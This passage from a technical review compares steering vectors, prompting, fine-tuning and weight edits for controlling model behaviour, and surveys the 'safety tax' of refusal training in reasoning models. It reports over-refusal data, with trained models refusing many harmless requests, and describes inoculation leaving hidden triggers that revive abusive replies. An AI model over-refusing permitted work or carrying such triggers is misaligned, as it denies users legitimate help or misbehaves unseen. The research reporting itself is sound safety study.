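The company then has to choose a layer and a strength. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which takes its vectors from a sparse autoencoder, tested each vector at 20 strengths on 20 instructions. That means generating and grading 400 replies for one concept, whereas prompting has no strength to tune.

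### Adding concepts and removing toxicity

Macocco and colleagues compared prompting, SFT and steering on base and instruction-tuned versions of four models: Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and SmolLM3 with 3 billion.

In the injection task, the model had to include one of 60 concepts, such as carrots, golf or the liver, in its replies to generic requests like "Describe a place." It wrote 1,000 replies of up to 100 tokens for each combination of concept and method. In the removal task, it had to avoid toxic language when replying to prompts that other researchers had written to provoke such language.

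For prompting, the researchers added a sentence such as "You are an expert of carrots" or a request for polite and harmless text. For SFT, they trained a rank-2 LoRA correction for 30 steps on 400 sentences about the concept or, for toxicity, on 455 toxic prompts with harmless continuations.

They also tested three steering methods. CAA is difference-of-means steering, applied to the attention outputs of every layer. ITI takes its direction from a classifier that separates the two sets of activations. Linear AcT learns to rescale and shift activations so that one set has the same distribution as the other.

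Steering could inject a concept on base models, but when it succeeded, fluency and instruction following fell sharply. Much of the loss came from replies that kept repeating the concept. CAA had the best trade-off of the three steering methods. Steering became less effective as the Qwen models got larger.

On instruction-tuned models, steering hardly injected concepts. The replies stayed fluent and relevant but were mostly indistinguishable from those of the unsteered model. Prompting and SFT did better than steering on both concept and fluency.

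The order reversed for toxicity, with all three steering methods removing more of it than prompting or SFT, often by a wide margin. The effect was smaller on instruction-tuned models, but steering usually still reduced toxicity at least slightly. This result is the closest to the company's case and seems to favour steering.

However, the experiment does not show how removing toxicity affected utility. The judge model often could not grade instruction following in the removal task because of its own safety training, and the published fluency grades come from the injection task. A steering method could have removed toxicity partly by making the replies worse, so the methods still need to be compared on utility at equal toxicity.

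The SFT runs also lasted only thirty steps with a rank-2 correction, which may be enough to make a model write about carrots but not to change how it responds to provocation. Toxicity was the only removal task, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters. Macocco and colleagues recommend testing each combination of model and method before using it.

### Can steering work on instruction-tuned models?

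Some kinds of steering can work on instruction-tuned models, despite the injection result. The vectors that Xu and colleagues trained on pairs of answers did well with two such models on AxBench, where less fluent text lowers the score.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains steering to imitate the changes a prompt makes to a model's activations. On AxBench tests with two Gemma 2 models, this method scored higher than prompting and several kinds of LoRA. Combining steering with a prompt made models follow instructions more accurately than the prompt alone did, though some models became less coherent.

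*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) describes FLAS, which moves an activation in several small steps and recalculates the direction at each one. The paper claims that FLAS is the first learned steering method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench. On Gemma-2-9B, FLAS scored 1.113 on concepts it had not seen in training. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reports 1.079 for prompting on the same model. If the two papers tested similar concepts, FLAS's lead over prompting is small, at 0.034.

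These methods need training, although they don't change the main model's weights. The fixed directions that Macocco and colleagues tested take less compute to produce, which may be why they failed. The control strength may also have been too low.

### A cheap test of fluency

Macocco and colleagues also looked for cheaper replacements for the judge. They averaged each measure over the replies for every combination of model and method, counting no control as a method, which gave 48 averages per measure. Across these averages, perplexity, measured with a separate 13-billion-parameter model, had a rank correlation of 0 with judged fluency. The type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, had a rank correlation of 0.81 with judged fluency.

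The examples show why perplexity failed as a measure of fluency. A reply that only repeated that carrots are carrots had a perplexity of 4.3, because each word was easy to predict. The question "What is the sound of the carrot?" is grammatical but had a perplexity of 50.3. SFT also tended to produce unusual, literary sentences, which raised perplexity without reducing fluency.

The type-token ratio detects repetition. "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" has ten words, six of them different, for a ratio of 0.6. Repeating the sentence ten times lowers the ratio to 0.06. However, a random list of different words would score a perfect 1, and longer texts score lower because they reuse common words such as "the". The measure worked here because steering damaged short replies mainly by making them repetitive, but Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would detect subtler damage from better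 methods.

### Turning a steering vector into weight edits

A steering vector pushes a whole layer in one direction, regardless of what the individual parts of the network are doing. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the vector to find the parts that already affect the attribute and edits only those. These parts are attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens, and single neurons in the feed-forward layers. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads and about 352,000 such neurons.

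Let W be the weights through which one part writes its output, h its input and v the steering vector for its layer. The edit is

ΔW = λ v̂ k̂ᵀ

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1 and k̂ is Wᵀv scaled to length 1. For an input h, the edit adds λ × (k̂ · h) of v̂ to the output. Because k̂ · h is proportional to the amount of v already in the output Wh, the edit strengthens or weakens an existing contribution. If the part writes nothing along v for a particular input, the edit changes nothing.

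The size of the edit depends on g, the cosine between v and the part's output for an average input:

λ = sign(g) × max( |g| − ρa, 0 ) / ( ρ(1 − a) )

Two settings, ρ and a, control the size and number of edits. With ρ = 0.2 and a = 0.8, a part with g = 0.30 gets a λ of 3.5, one with g = 0.10 is not edited, and one with g = −0.20 gets a λ of −1. A negative λ weakens a part that usually counteracts the attribute.

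Each edit is a rank-1 correction, like the smallest LoRA update, but it comes from the formula instead of gradient training. The company would still have to search for good settings. For Llama-2-7B, Sun and colleagues searched a coarse grid of 125 combinations and then a finer grid of the same size.

They tested safety by measuring how often the model refused harmful requests disguised by two automated attacks. Utility was average accuracy on commonsense, programming and school mathematics. All figures are percentages:

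| Model and method | Attacks refused | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original | 49.9 | 35.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, AUSteer, balanced setting | 77.2 | 30.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, AUSteer, safest setting | 87.5 | 16.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, Steer2Edit | 88.2 | 28.0 |
| Llama-2-70B, original | 66.6 | 51.8 |
| Llama-2-70B, steering, strength 1.0 | 78.9 | 48.1 |
| Llama-2-70B, steering, strength 1.5 | 79.4 | 37.9 |
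| Llama-2-70B, Steer2Edit | 97.0 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, original | 73.9 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, steering, strength 0.5 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Steer2Edit | 98.2 | 76.0 |

AUSteer, a steering method that changes only selected activations, preserved much less of Llama-2-7B's utility than Steer2Edit at similar safety. Steer2Edit therefore offers a better trade-off between safety and utility than the steering methods, but both Llama models still lost a lot of utility. On the 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy in school mathematics fell from 48.3% to 26.9%. Only Qwen came close to becoming safer without losing utility.

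The edit made Llama-2-7B safer without simply making it refuse everything. On about 1,000 harmless prompts that looked suspicious, the original model refused 60.1% and the edited version 66.4%. Ordinary steering refused a similar share of these prompts, 65.8%, when it refused only 60.5% of the attacks.

Making the edits depend on the input also helped preserve utility. When Sun and colleagues replaced k̂ with a direction based only on the average input, Llama-2-7B refused about as many attacks (87.9%), but its utility fell to 21.8%.

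Steer2Edit also compares its method with full fine-tuning and rank-1 LoRA. Full fine-tuning raised refusal rates but often caused excessive refusal and a collapse in utility, especially on a Mistral model. Rank-1 LoRA had almost no effect. In the truthfulness and reasoning-length experiments, full fine-tuning did no better than steering overall, and LoRA again had very little effect.

That comparison is a weak test of fine-tuning because both versions trained only on the small set of examples that showed the desired attribute. For safety, the training data contained refusals but no helpful answers, which can easily make a model refuse too much. Mixing in ordinary requests or replaying the model's own answers might have prevented much of the damage. The results support Steer2Edit for a company that has only a few examples and no budget for a better training set.

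Sun and colleagues also count the lack of inference overhead as an advantage over steering. This advantage is small for a fixed vector, because adding the same vector to every token is equivalent to changing a layer's bias, as the formula from Xu and colleagues shows. The company could therefore store the vector in the model and serve it normally. This isn't possible with methods such as FLAS, which recalculate the direction for each activation.

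### Steering during training

A steering vector can also keep a model from learning something unwanted. If the company has to train on conversations that include abusive staff replies, it can add a vector for abuse to the activations during training and remove the vector afterwards. Researchers call this preventative steering, and they call the vector for a character trait a persona vector. Lambert explains that software can extract such a vector from a written description of the trait.

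The idea comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), by researchers in Anthropic's Fellows Program and their colleagues. Pushing a model towards abuse during training can prevent it from learning to be abusive, because the push supplies what the weights would otherwise have to learn. Suppose the loss on the abusive replies is lowest when the activations contain 3 units of v, and the model starts with 1. Ordinary SFT raises the model's own share to 3. If the trainer adds 2 units, the total is already 3, so changing the weights along v would not lower the loss. If the trainer adds 4, training lowers the model's own share to −1, and the model ends up less abusive than it began.

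*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for this overshoot in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on replies that gave deliberately harmful advice. Ordinary training raised the model's activations along the "evil" vector by 5.7, while training with the vector added at strength 2 lowered them by 7.0. At this strength, the vector also raised the training loss from 3.70 to 3.97 nats, so it did more than explain the bad replies in advance.

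A judge scored the model's "evil" behaviour from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.3 with steering at strength 2, and 2.8 at strength 9. A random vector of the same length gave almost no protection. Overshoot only partly explains the effect of steering. When the researchers removed the part of the gradient along the vector, steering still protected the model, though less well.

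Preventative steering also interfered with harmless learning. In a second experiment, the same bad replies were in capital letters, and the researchers wanted the model to learn the capitals but not the malice. Without steering, the model wrote 99.4% of its replies in capitals. At strength 2, that fell to 50.8%, and stronger settings blocked the habit almost entirely. The company could therefore lose part of the house style it was trying to teach. This test does not show whether the model would learn fewer facts from the manuals.

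### What an unchanged MMLU score leaves out

*Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) extended the original work. According to *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026), Chen and Arditi recommend preventative steering because it preserves MMLU accuracy. Tang and colleagues tested this independently on three models and found that varying the steering strength for any one trait changed MMLU accuracy by at most 2.1 points. Their starting point was a model already fine-tuned on the trait data, so the test shows that steering added little further loss, but not that fine-tuning itself was harmless.

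MMLU missed large changes in safety. Tang and colleagues trained models on answers that contained invented facts, with and without a hallucination vector. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and the hallucination score after steering:

| Model | Harmful requests, no steering | Harmful requests, strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 |
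|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 | 22.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 | 4.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 | 6.3 | 70.0 |

The vector changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination. This side effect was welcome, probably because steering countered damage that the fine-tuning data had done to refusals. With a vector for sycophancy (flattering agreement), the success rate of harmful requests on Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Safety improved on another test, and each result came from a single run, so the size of that increase is uncertain. The company should still test refusals after using a vector meant only to prevent abuse.

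### Using a prompt or an adapter instead of a vector

The company could get a similar effect with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model to be abusive in the training prompts and then removing that instruction. Grant and colleagues compared the two methods at settings that weakened the capital-letters habit by about the same amount. The prompts reduced "evil" behaviour to 31.5, and the vector reduced it to 37.5.

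Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the prompt with a LoRA adapter that they train to show the unwanted trait. They freeze this adapter, attach it while a second adapter learns the real task, and then discard it. The method works even for behaviour that a prompt cannot produce, such as hate speech from a model that refuses to write it.

They tested nine pairs of wanted and unwanted traits. Methods that more often suppressed the unwanted trait preserved less of the wanted one. On average, their adapters had a better trade-off than prompts or steering vectors, but the confidence intervals were too wide to show how much better. A KL penalty on neutral text did worst overall, but it protects the model's general behaviour and cannot distinguish between the two traits.

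Inoculation prompts also left hidden triggers. Text that resembled or contradicted the training instruction could bring the unwanted trait back. For example, a customer who wrote "you are a rude support agent" might get abusive replies from a model that had passed its ordinary tests. The basic inoculation adapter produced fewer and weaker triggers. A more complex version preserved more of the wanted trait but produced more triggers.

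### Controlling only the risky conversations

For any given pass rate, the minimum KL divergence from the base model is the same whether the company uses a prompt, a vector or new weights, so none of these methods avoids the trade-off in general. Guided decoding can come close to that minimum if the guide's estimates are accurate, but it adds computation to every token. Fixed steering vectors avoid this extra computation but often make the text less fluent. A prompt usually keeps the text fluent but may fail under provocation.

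One practical advantage of inference-time control is that the company can switch it on only for some conversations. In the earlier example, only 2% of support conversations involved an abusive customer. If a small classifier detects these conversations and the guide runs only on them, the guide's average cost per token falls by a factor of 50. Reinforcement learning would then break even after about 230 million replies instead of 4.6 million, before counting the classifier's cost. Requests for French or code would go to the unchanged model. A separate LoRA correction can also be applied selectively if the company does not merge it into the weights.

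The classifier's errors limit how much control is possible. Suppose it misses 10% of furious customers, and the uncontrolled model is abusive to 10% of those it misses. Even if the control worked perfectly whenever it was on, furious customers as a group would still receive abuse 1% of the time, which is the maximum allowed at δ = 0.99. The customers whom the classifier misses would still face a 10% risk of abuse.

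## Safety training of reasoning models

Politeness is fairly easy to add because a courteous reply looks much like the other replies from the company's model. Refusal is harder to teach to a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Suppose the company switches to such a model to diagnose faults in its products. It wants the model to refuse to help with crimes without getting worse at diagnosing faults, and it still has a budget for only one ordinary training run.

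### Why short refusals do so much damage

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built DirectRefusal, a training set with 1,000 harmful requests. Every example has the same one-sentence reasoning, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a brief refusal.

Learning to write that sentence is a much bigger change than learning to respond safely. One of their models gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful requests. If it had a 39.6% chance of responding safely to each such request, the smallest change that makes every response safe is −ln 0.396, or 0.93 nats. Always writing that exact sentence requires a change of 13.8 nats if, as in the earlier example, the model would have written it once in a million replies.

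The set also contains no harmless requests, so the training loss does not penalize the model for opening every reply with the fixed sentence. The model can therefore start using the sentence on mathematics problems, where it cuts off the reasoning the model needs, and on harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, reduces utility, but a test that contains only harmful requests will not detect it. The label "harmful" can also be doubtful. One of the harmful questions that Huang and colleagues use as an example asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, which a translator might need.

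### The size of the tax

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each, all built on the same Qwen chat model. They ran five passes of SFT on either DirectRefusal or 1,000 examples from SafeChain, a dataset with long, varied reasoning about each request. The table gives the results for s1.1-32B in percent. The reasoning tests cover competition mathematics (AIME), hard science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH-500).

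| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| With SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Safety training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered reasoning accuracy by 30.9 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points but removed only about half of the harmful answers. On the other two models, DirectRefusal reduced GPQA accuracy by about 15 points.

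Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable, but one of their models lost accuracy without becoming safer. SafeChain lowered the GPQA accuracy of the third model, LIMO-32B, by 8.1 points, while its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. They tested only SFT, at one learning rate, and say that the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

Training on DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, or 1.3 GPU-hours, and training on SafeChain took 2.0 GPU-hours because its examples are longer. A company could easily afford either, so a remedy has to preserve reasoning without adding much compute.

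### Rewriting the refusals in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, change only the data. They suspect that the damage comes from training on text that the model would not have written itself. Their method, DGR, has three steps:

1. The model receives each example's reasoning and refusal separately, and rewrites them in its own words.
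2. Software rejects rewrites that run past 5,000 tokens or comment on the instructions instead of carrying them out, and restores the original text in their place.
3. Ordinary SFT follows on the resulting examples.

This closely resembles the single rewrite that Karan and colleagues tested on chemistry and medicine. The earlier operation counts imply that reading and rewriting the data once adds about 13% to the computation for five training passes if the text does not get longer, but DirectRefusal's one-sentence reasoning may well get longer when rewritten.

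DGR was tested on s1.1-7B with three datasets, DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. STAR-1 contains reasoning based on a written safety policy, and R1-ACT contains a structured assessment of whether each request is harmful. In the table, "reasoning" is average accuracy on four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge. "Safe" is the average share of safe answers on three safety tests, and "harmful" is the share of harmful answers on a fourth, BeaverTails. All figures are percentages.

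| Training | Reasoning | Safe | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 38.3 | 55.1 |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 99.5 | 1.2 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7 | 96.3 | 1.9 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 98.4 | 17.1 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1 | 98.1 | 4.8 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 98.4 | 40.0 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3 | 98.4 | 39.9 |
| DirectRefusal, QLoRA | 58.0 | 38.3 | 56.8 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten, QLoRA | 59.2 | 98.7 | 4.7 |

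With full fine-tuning, rewriting the training data recovered 77% of the lost reasoning accuracy for DirectRefusal, 58% for R1-ACT and 20% for STAR-1. On s1.1-32B, average reasoning accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original DirectRefusal data, but only to 60.1% with the rewritten data. The share of safe answers was slightly lower with the rewritten data, at 93.9% compared with 97.0%.

The size of the tax is uncertain. Xie and colleagues used the same 32-billion-parameter model, dataset, learning rate and number of passes as Huang and colleagues, but MATH-500 accuracy fell by 18 points, compared with 43 in Huang and colleagues' experiment. In Xie and colleagues' experiments on the 7-billion-parameter model, training on 600 original examples gave an accuracy of 16.4% in one comparison and 29.0% in another. A five-point gain in a single run may therefore not mean that a remedy works.

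Xie and colleagues also report that reasoning accuracy falls as the model's answers to mathematics problems become less similar to its earlier answers. This is weak evidence that the change in answers causes the drop in accuracy, since a model that stops solving problems for any reason will write different text. A better test kept the number of examples at 600 and raised the share of rewritten ones from none to all. Accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, a larger gain than variation between runs could explain.

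### Ten examples are enough to cause over-refusal

Training on ten examples from any of the three datasets raised the average share of safe answers from 38.3% to at least 88%. Xie and colleagues take this to mean that the model could already identify harmful requests, and that training only had to make it use this ability when answering.

However, training on those ten examples also caused over-refusal. Before this training, the model refused none of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest. After training on ten examples from each dataset, it refused 48% with DirectRefusal, 70% with STAR-1 and 56% with R1-ACT. With the full datasets, the rates were 50%, 51% and 19%, respectively.

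R1-ACT's full dataset did best, probably because it includes harmless requests that the model should answer. The sample of ten had only harmful requests, so the model learned to write a refusal after the assessment template every time. Adding harmless examples is therefore a more direct fix for over-refusal than rewriting. The over-refusal figures are for ordinary SFT, so they do not show whether DGR helps.

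### Changing fewer weights

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the original DirectRefusal data but restricted the weight update. They trained three reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Full fine-tuning again made the models safer but worse at reasoning. Rank-1 LoRA on the feed-forward layers made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level. The 14-billion-parameter model became slightly worse on code and the 8-billion-parameter model slightly worse on AIME, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved. The main results appear only as plots, so exact scores are not available.

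Higher ranks did no better. Correcting only the 16 middle layers of the largest model worked about as well as correcting all 48 layers for mathematics and science, but slightly less well for code.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain this with a linear model that learns an old task and then a new one. If the rank r is at least the rank k that the new task needs, they prove that the loss on the old task is at most

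C × (r − k) / D

plus a small term. C is the loss of a model that has forgotten the old task completely, and D measures how many directions in the weights the old task is spread over. Suppose refusal needs rank 1 and the developer picks rank 4. If D is 100, the limit is 3% of C, but if D is 5, it is 60%. Reasoning is plausibly spread over many directions and refusal over few, which would make this an ideal case for LoRA.

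The theory also predicts that LoRA will help less when the ability to be preserved is simpler. LoRA did not produce a good trade-off when an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter chat model received the same safety training. This result fits the prediction, but the model was also smaller and the tests were different, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

LoRA usually uses a third less computation per pass than full fine-tuning, but the researchers ran it for ten passes instead of five, so a complete run takes about a third more computation. They saved the model after every pass, and a developer could stop training as soon as the model was safe enough.

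Xie and colleagues got a very different result with QLoRA. Training on the original DirectRefusal data did not change the model's scores on the three safety tests. The most likely reason is the learning rate, which was a fifth of the rate they used for full fine-tuning, whereas Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA usually needs about ten times the full fine-tuning rate. At the same low rate, training on the rewritten data made the model safe with no loss of reasoning. A low learning rate may be enough when the training text is close to the model's own writing.

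Xue and Mirzasoleiman's main tests do not cover over-refusal or jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The mathematics scores show that their models did not refuse everything. However, DirectRefusal contains only harmful requests, so a company should assume some over-refusal until it has tested for it.

### Rewarding safe reasoning

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, so the model trains on its own reasoning instead of a fixed text. (This is a different team from the Sun and colleagues who developed Steer2Edit.) Training starts with a warm-up of one SFT pass over 100 examples of careful safety reasoning, which amounts to a single weight update at the batch size of 128.

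The next stage selects prompts by difficulty. The model answers each prompt several times, and the average reward is used to measure how hard the prompt is. The researchers discard the easiest tenth and sample mostly from prompts of medium difficulty, because a group of replies that all get the same reward gives GRPO no training signal. With four replies per prompt and a pass-or-fail reward, all four get the same reward in 81% of groups at a pass rate of 95%, but in only 12.5% at a pass rate of 50%. In one comparison, training on randomly chosen prompts never converged.

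GPT-4o then scores four things:

- whether the reasoning recognises the harmful intent
- whether the reasoning and the answer are free of harmful content
- whether the two agree
- whether the answer gives useful advice along with the refusal

The rewards that Sun and colleagues call verifiable are a language model's judgements, although people agreed with them 90% to 94% of the time.

The training data includes reasoning problems, and a form of gradient projection protects performance on them. Unlike the plain version described earlier, it removes part of the safety gradient only when that part would make reasoning worse. The method protects only the reasoning problems whose gradients conflict least with safety training. This preserves more of the safety gradient, but it leaves out the problems that most need protection.

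The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, in percent. StrongREJECT scores are averages over plain harmful requests and two kinds of jailbreak. Reasoning is the average of five tests, and false refusals are averages over three sets of harmless prompts. A dash marks a score missing from the paper's main tables.

| Training | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Reasoning | False refusals |
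|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 53.2 | 65.5 | 4.7 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 98.9 | 89.6 | 61.5 | 35.0 |
| GRPO, one safety reward | 93.2 | 99.2 | 61.8 | – |
| SAVeR², no harmless prompts | 99.6 | 98.4 | 64.8 | 47.7 |
| SAVeR², with harmless prompts | 96.5 | 95.6 | – | 22.3 |

SAVeR² preserved average reasoning accuracy almost completely, but the number of problems solved on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 66 to 56 out of 166. Without the gradient projection, the model solved only two fewer problems and scored 2.5 points lower on MATH-500, so the evidence that projection helps is weak.

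The paper's main safety scores come from the version trained without harmless prompts, which refused almost half of the harmless requests. Adding harmless prompts cut false refusals to 22.3% and lowered safety by about three points. The model trained with them was roughly as safe as the model trained on STAR-1 and refused fewer harmless requests, but it still refused them almost five times as often as the original model.

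Plain GRPO reduced reasoning accuracy about as much as SFT on STAR-1 did, even though it trained on the model's own samples. Fresh sampling alone therefore did not prevent the loss, unlike in the forgetting experiments described earlier.

SAVeR² also costs far more than the other remedies. Training ran for up to 160 steps on eight H200 GPUs, with four replies per prompt and up to 15,360 tokens per reply. If the batch size of 48 counts prompts, this comes to up to about 31,000 replies, each of which GPT-4o graded on several points. The paper's training settings do not include GPU-hours. A 7-billion-parameter grader gave nearly the same safety scores as GPT-4o, so using it instead could reduce the grading bill. For the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, training took 500 steps on 1,024 Huawei Ascend chips.

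The three remedies cannot be ranked in a single table. Xie and colleagues used s1.1 models, while Sun and colleagues, like Xue and Mirzasoleiman, used DeepSeek's distilled models. The latter two teams used two of the same models and some of the same tests, but only Sun and colleagues give exact scores in their main results.

### When reasoning training weakens safety

All these methods repair a model after reasoning training has made it less safe. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, reasoning training raised the rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to between 29.5% and 60.4%, depending on the model.

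In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train models on 10,000 reasoning examples with no harmful content. Qwen2.5-3B then complied with 20.3% of harmful requests, up from 10.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B with 25.3%, up from 13.3%. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3 3B did not show the same combination of weaker safety and preserved reasoning. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that the three safest of 32 models were all reasoning models, though their developers may have given them better safety training. The same study warns that distillation and later training can make models less safe.

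To find a cause, Zhu and colleagues computed two difference-of-means vectors at each layer, one separating refusal from compliance and the other separating correct from incorrect reasoning. In the middle and later layers, the two vectors were slightly opposed, with a cosine of about −0.13. Less than 2% of the squared length of a step towards better reasoning therefore lies along the refusal direction, but this component can add up over thousands of updates.

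After training, a simple classifier could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests with 98% accuracy using the model's activations. The model apparently still represented harmfulness but no longer acted on it. That would explain why ten examples were enough to restore refusals in the experiment by Xie and colleagues.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the SFT loss during reasoning training. If h is a layer's activation, h₀ the original model's activation and v the safety direction, scaled to length 1, the penalty grows with

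( (h − h₀) · v )²

summed over chosen layers. Suppose v is (1, 0) and training moves an activation by (−3, 4). The penalty counts 3² = 9 for the movement along v and nothing for the rest. A KL penalty would restrain any change in the outputs, while this one leaves the model free to learn in every other direction. Because of the square, it resists movement towards refusal as well as away from it, so it preserves the safety that the model already had.

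The layers that need the penalty are not obvious in advance. When Zhu and colleagues penalised too few layers, the drift moved to others, so they had to penalise more. They report that the penalty restored safety in both Qwen models and preserved reasoning scores, with no safety training data beyond the pairs of replies that define v. Their safety tests do not measure over-refusal.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, activations in the key layers moved away from refusal by an average of 7.1 units. The explanation fits the smaller model poorly, because its activations moved in both directions, with an average shift of almost zero, yet its harmful answers still doubled.

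### Is the tax inherent?

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says in its definition of the safety tax that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance, and adds that the known remedies still leave a slight loss. Some of the results above fit this view. With full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal, DGR left both s1.1 models eight or nine points below their original reasoning scores. The opposed directions that Zhu and colleagues found also suggest a small conflict inside some models.

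There is stronger evidence that most of the loss comes from unsuitable data and unrestricted updates. With the same 1,000 harmful requests, rewriting the replies cut the loss on s1.1-7B from 39 points to 9, and combining the rewrites with QLoRA removed it. Rank-1 LoRA avoided most of the loss even with the original replies, so the data cannot be the only cause. The loss from a given dataset also varies between models. Training on STAR-1 lowered reasoning performance by 17 points for s1.1-7B and by only 4 for DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, although the reasoning tests were different.

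Some of the measured loss in accuracy may come from models declining to work through problems they could still solve. This would be an alignment tax without forgetting, and it would explain why rewording the refusals recovers so much accuracy. Xie and colleagues found that their models kept repeating the refusal sentences from the training data, and they use this to explain why the answers to mathematics problems changed so much.

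Over-refusal is more likely to be partly unavoidable, because of cases like the earlier question about disabling a safety catch. SAVeR² still refused 22.3% of harmless requests, which is probably well above the unavoidable minimum, since many of those requests only sound dangerous. Remedies need to be compared at equal rates of false refusal, but the main results for DGR and LoRA do not allow that.
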